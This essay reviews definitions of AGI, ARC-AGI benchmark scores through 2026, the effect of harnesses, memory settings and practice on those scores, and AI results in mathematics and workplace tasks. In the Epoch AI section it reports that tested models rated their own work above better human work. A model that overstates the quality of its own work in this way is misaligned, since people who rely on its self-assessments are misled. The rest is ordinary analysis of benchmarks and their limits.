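Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the standard for AGI at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like Chollet, they draw on a theory of human abilities that separates reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge. They give credit for both, whereas Chollet keeps knowledge out of his test as far as he can. An employer would learn more from their approach about whether to use a system now, and more from Chollet's about how the system would cope if the work changed.

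*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, argues that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, and that Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The second criticism applies more to ARC than to Chollet's definition, which covers any set of tasks. But nobody can compute the definition's formula, so people have had to use ARC's puzzles as a substitute.

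Chollet has also changed how much he reads into ARC scores. In 2019 he suggested that a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the idea highly speculative. In 2024 he told Patel that a score of 80 per cent would "quite possibly" put AI on track for AGI, but he would want to see it from a model whose training hadn't tried to anticipate the test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a later remark in which Chollet calls ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of the ability to reason about new problems, and says that failing it shows a near-total inability to adapt. On that later view, failing the test is much more informative than passing it.

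## What AI results since late 2024 show about the distinction

Six months after Chollet told Patel what a score of 80 per cent on his puzzles would mean, an AI system passed that mark. On 20 December 2024, he announced on ARC Prize's *Blog* a breakthrough by o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. A preview version solved 75.7 per cent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, and later raised the estimate to $200. Two people had scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles, according to the organisation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

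Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not met before, which he had thought beyond language models. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, guided by some judgement of which were promising, which is close to the program search he had described to Patel. He still didn't consider it AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and he expected it to score below 30 per cent on a harder version of the test. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it was the kind of preparation Chollet had told Patel he wanted to exclude. He now proposed another sign of AGI, that people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

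### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or use rules that depend on context, and the designers tried to remove any that brute-force search could solve. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve the puzzles, though any one person might have scored far below 100 per cent. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which used much less computing power than the preview, scored under 3 per cent.

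ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, with no rules and no stated goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a model and first-time human players need on each level, and a model gets 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the people do. People can complete all the games. The best verified model scored 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July.

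Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how ARC Prize ran the test. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the record when it grows long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar gap for the newest models. The table combines those figures with the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6.2's Astra and Sol variants together.

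| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The games are still expensive for a machine to play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, for the whole hidden set, the 62.7 per cent run cost $26,098 and the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

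Astra needed less experience, however. With the adapter, and at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. Of all the ARC results, this is the closest to skill-acquisition efficiency, because it counts the actions a player takes before succeeding. But it counts only what happens inside the game, while Chollet's formula also counts priors. Nobody knows how much of Astra's training was useful preparation.

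### When the test gets in the way

A model can fail because of the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The scores tripled when OpenAI's researchers turned on two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. With both on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

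ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as a way to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The standard set-up is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't lose their train of thought between moves.

Other improvements are harder to credit to the model. Zeng and colleagues built a harness (the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions) called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan with it. Schema scored about 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models, and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 models, compared with Sol's official score of 13 per cent. The team reran games that went badly and kept the better result, which inflates the scores. NVIDIA (2026)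 used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30 to 100 per cent. A memory would help with almost any long task, but instructions to work out a game's rules and test them are advice on how to play. By Chollet's argument about chess programs, some of the intelligence in Schema's score belongs to its designers.

Cost limits can also lower a score. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, contest entries get $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In the same season, a system from the company Poetiq scored 54 per cent at about $31 a puzzle. The contest result was therefore a fair guide to what AI could do cheaply, but it understated what AI could do with a larger budget. In 2026 the contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent.

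### When developers can practise

High scores, by contrast, may reflect memorized answers or practice. ARC Prize reports record-high scores only on puzzles it withholds, and it argues that hidden games "can't be memorized". Systems therefore can't rely on a stored list of answers, but they can still practice on thousands of similar puzzles, which Chollet warned about in 2024.

There is some evidence of such practice. Models receive the ARC grids as digits, each standing for a colour. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own analysis, reports that models used the right colours without being told which colour each digit stood for. They had presumably learned the code from ARC material in their training data. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far smaller than a leading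 chatbot, that scored 36 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model this small can hardly have broad abilities, but it would have beaten every entry in the previous year's contest if its score carried over to the private puzzles.

Skill at one version of ARC-AGI also transfers poorly to the next. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to cope with the unfamiliar, the ARC-AGI-3 score should be much higher. Part of the drop may come from lost memory, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but even tripling the score would leave it below 8 per cent.

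Astra's record of play is the best evidence on the other side. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, noting where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find routes. When guards appeared, it added rules for combat, then a model of their patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Practice on other games may well have taught it to work this way, but the rules of this one were new to it, and it changed its methods as it learned them, much as Piaget's children adjusted old schemes to new objects.

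A model's score on the day a new kind of test appears is better evidence than its score six months later, because developers have had less chance to prepare. AI has done badly on that measure each time. The test conditions partly explain the low starting scores, at least for the games, so a new format with memory switched on from the first day would give clearer evidence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of its test in the first quarter of 2027.

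Chollet's position has moved a long way since the Patel interview. In its December 2025 review, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems with the invention of language models, but maintained that AGI still needed new ideas. In its September 2026 report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize credited the model with "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI, explaining that the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the world. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

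The fourth version will test what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones, which is more than adaptation. In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize commits to tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI, but most people seldom have a significant new idea. ARC Prize also claims there that only humans are capable of open-ended discovery, which recent AI results in mathematics make harder to defend.

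### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

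OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company obtained its proof. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them this solution, and passed useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof about 88 hours after the start.

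Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built blowups by stacking infinitely many well-behaved solutions in a cascade. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was rough. The prize question requires a smooth total force, so the missing step was a cascade that kept it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already built such a cascade for the frictionless equations, with much help from AI models. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof, which they hadn't published.

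Buckmaster suspects that their work reached OpenAI. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and almost nobody else he knew of was approaching the problem using a smooth force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account of asking OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. The company told him that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI wrote its first prompt after hearing about the pair's progress.

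OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it. It pointed out that the proofs differ, and that its own result on frictionless fluids needs no outside force, while the pair's does. It said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model, a period that would cover the August breakthrough but not the earlier work.

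The public evidence doesn't settle whether the smooth cascade came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's drafts. OpenAI tried every version of the question, which could innocently explain the choice of route, and the agents could have found the pair's papers in the stored copy of the internet they had access to. If the cascade did come from the drafts, the agents only extended it to fluids with friction. Otherwise, they found the missing step in a programme that two people had spent years developing.

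### Old methods, new answers

The elliptic-curve record involves less invention. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers and fractions. Known solutions can be combined to produce more, and the curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) describes how Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised that bound to 29. They returned to the surface behind the 2006 record, which gives a family of curves with 17 independent solutions each. They then searched the family for promising curves and found one with 12 more independent solutions.

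The research group Epoch AI had set finding an elliptic curve of rank 30 as a challenge in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would need "a useful new idea" to meet it. In August 2026, Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, produced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days over a search that had occupied mathematicians for years. A poster on a mathematics forum, theHigherGeometer (2026), credits the next record, 32, to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. The AI-assisted searches used the technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and a headline in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, presents the race as showing AI's current limits.

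A problem can stay open even when people know what to do. The search may be too long or too dull, or the few people who understand the method may be busy with something else. The saying is about not knowing what to do, so a new record doesn't by itself show intelligence in that sense. In the elliptic-curve case, the method was already available. The strategy available to the Navier–Stokes agents was incomplete, and completing it took more than following instructions.

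A system would clearly have found a method itself if the main idea appeared nowhere in its training data or in anything it could look up. Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts from before 2021, the year of Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation, and seeing whether it found the cascade. Few human mathematicians would pass an equivalent test. Buckmaster and Alpöge also started from the cascade, and nobody concludes that they weren't using intelligence. Piaget's standard was also lower, since Lucienne opened the matchbox with actions she had already learned.

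### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, that require a model to gather context and use tools. Staff mark the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

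Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

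Staying with a first attempt is the opposite of groping, and it seems odd given Astra's repeated revisions in the maze game. The difference may lie in the feedback. A game responds to every move, a proof checker rejects a faulty step, and anyone can verify a solution to an equation, but a research plan gets no such feedback. According to the summary of ARC Prize's 2025 analysis, improving answers by repeated refinement requires a model to know enough about the subject and to have a reliable way to check its attempts. Epoch's research tasks don't provide a reliable check, and a model that overrates its own work can't provide one either.

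The test is limited as evidence about novelty. It covers one organisation's work, the marking depends on its staff's judgement, and a newcomer might fail some tasks only because they don't know the house standards. Much of the work is also routine for the employees who do it. On Chollet's account, they need little intelligence for such tasks, while a model given them for the first time needs more. The comparison therefore favours the employees, just as years of training data favour a model on a familiar benchmark.
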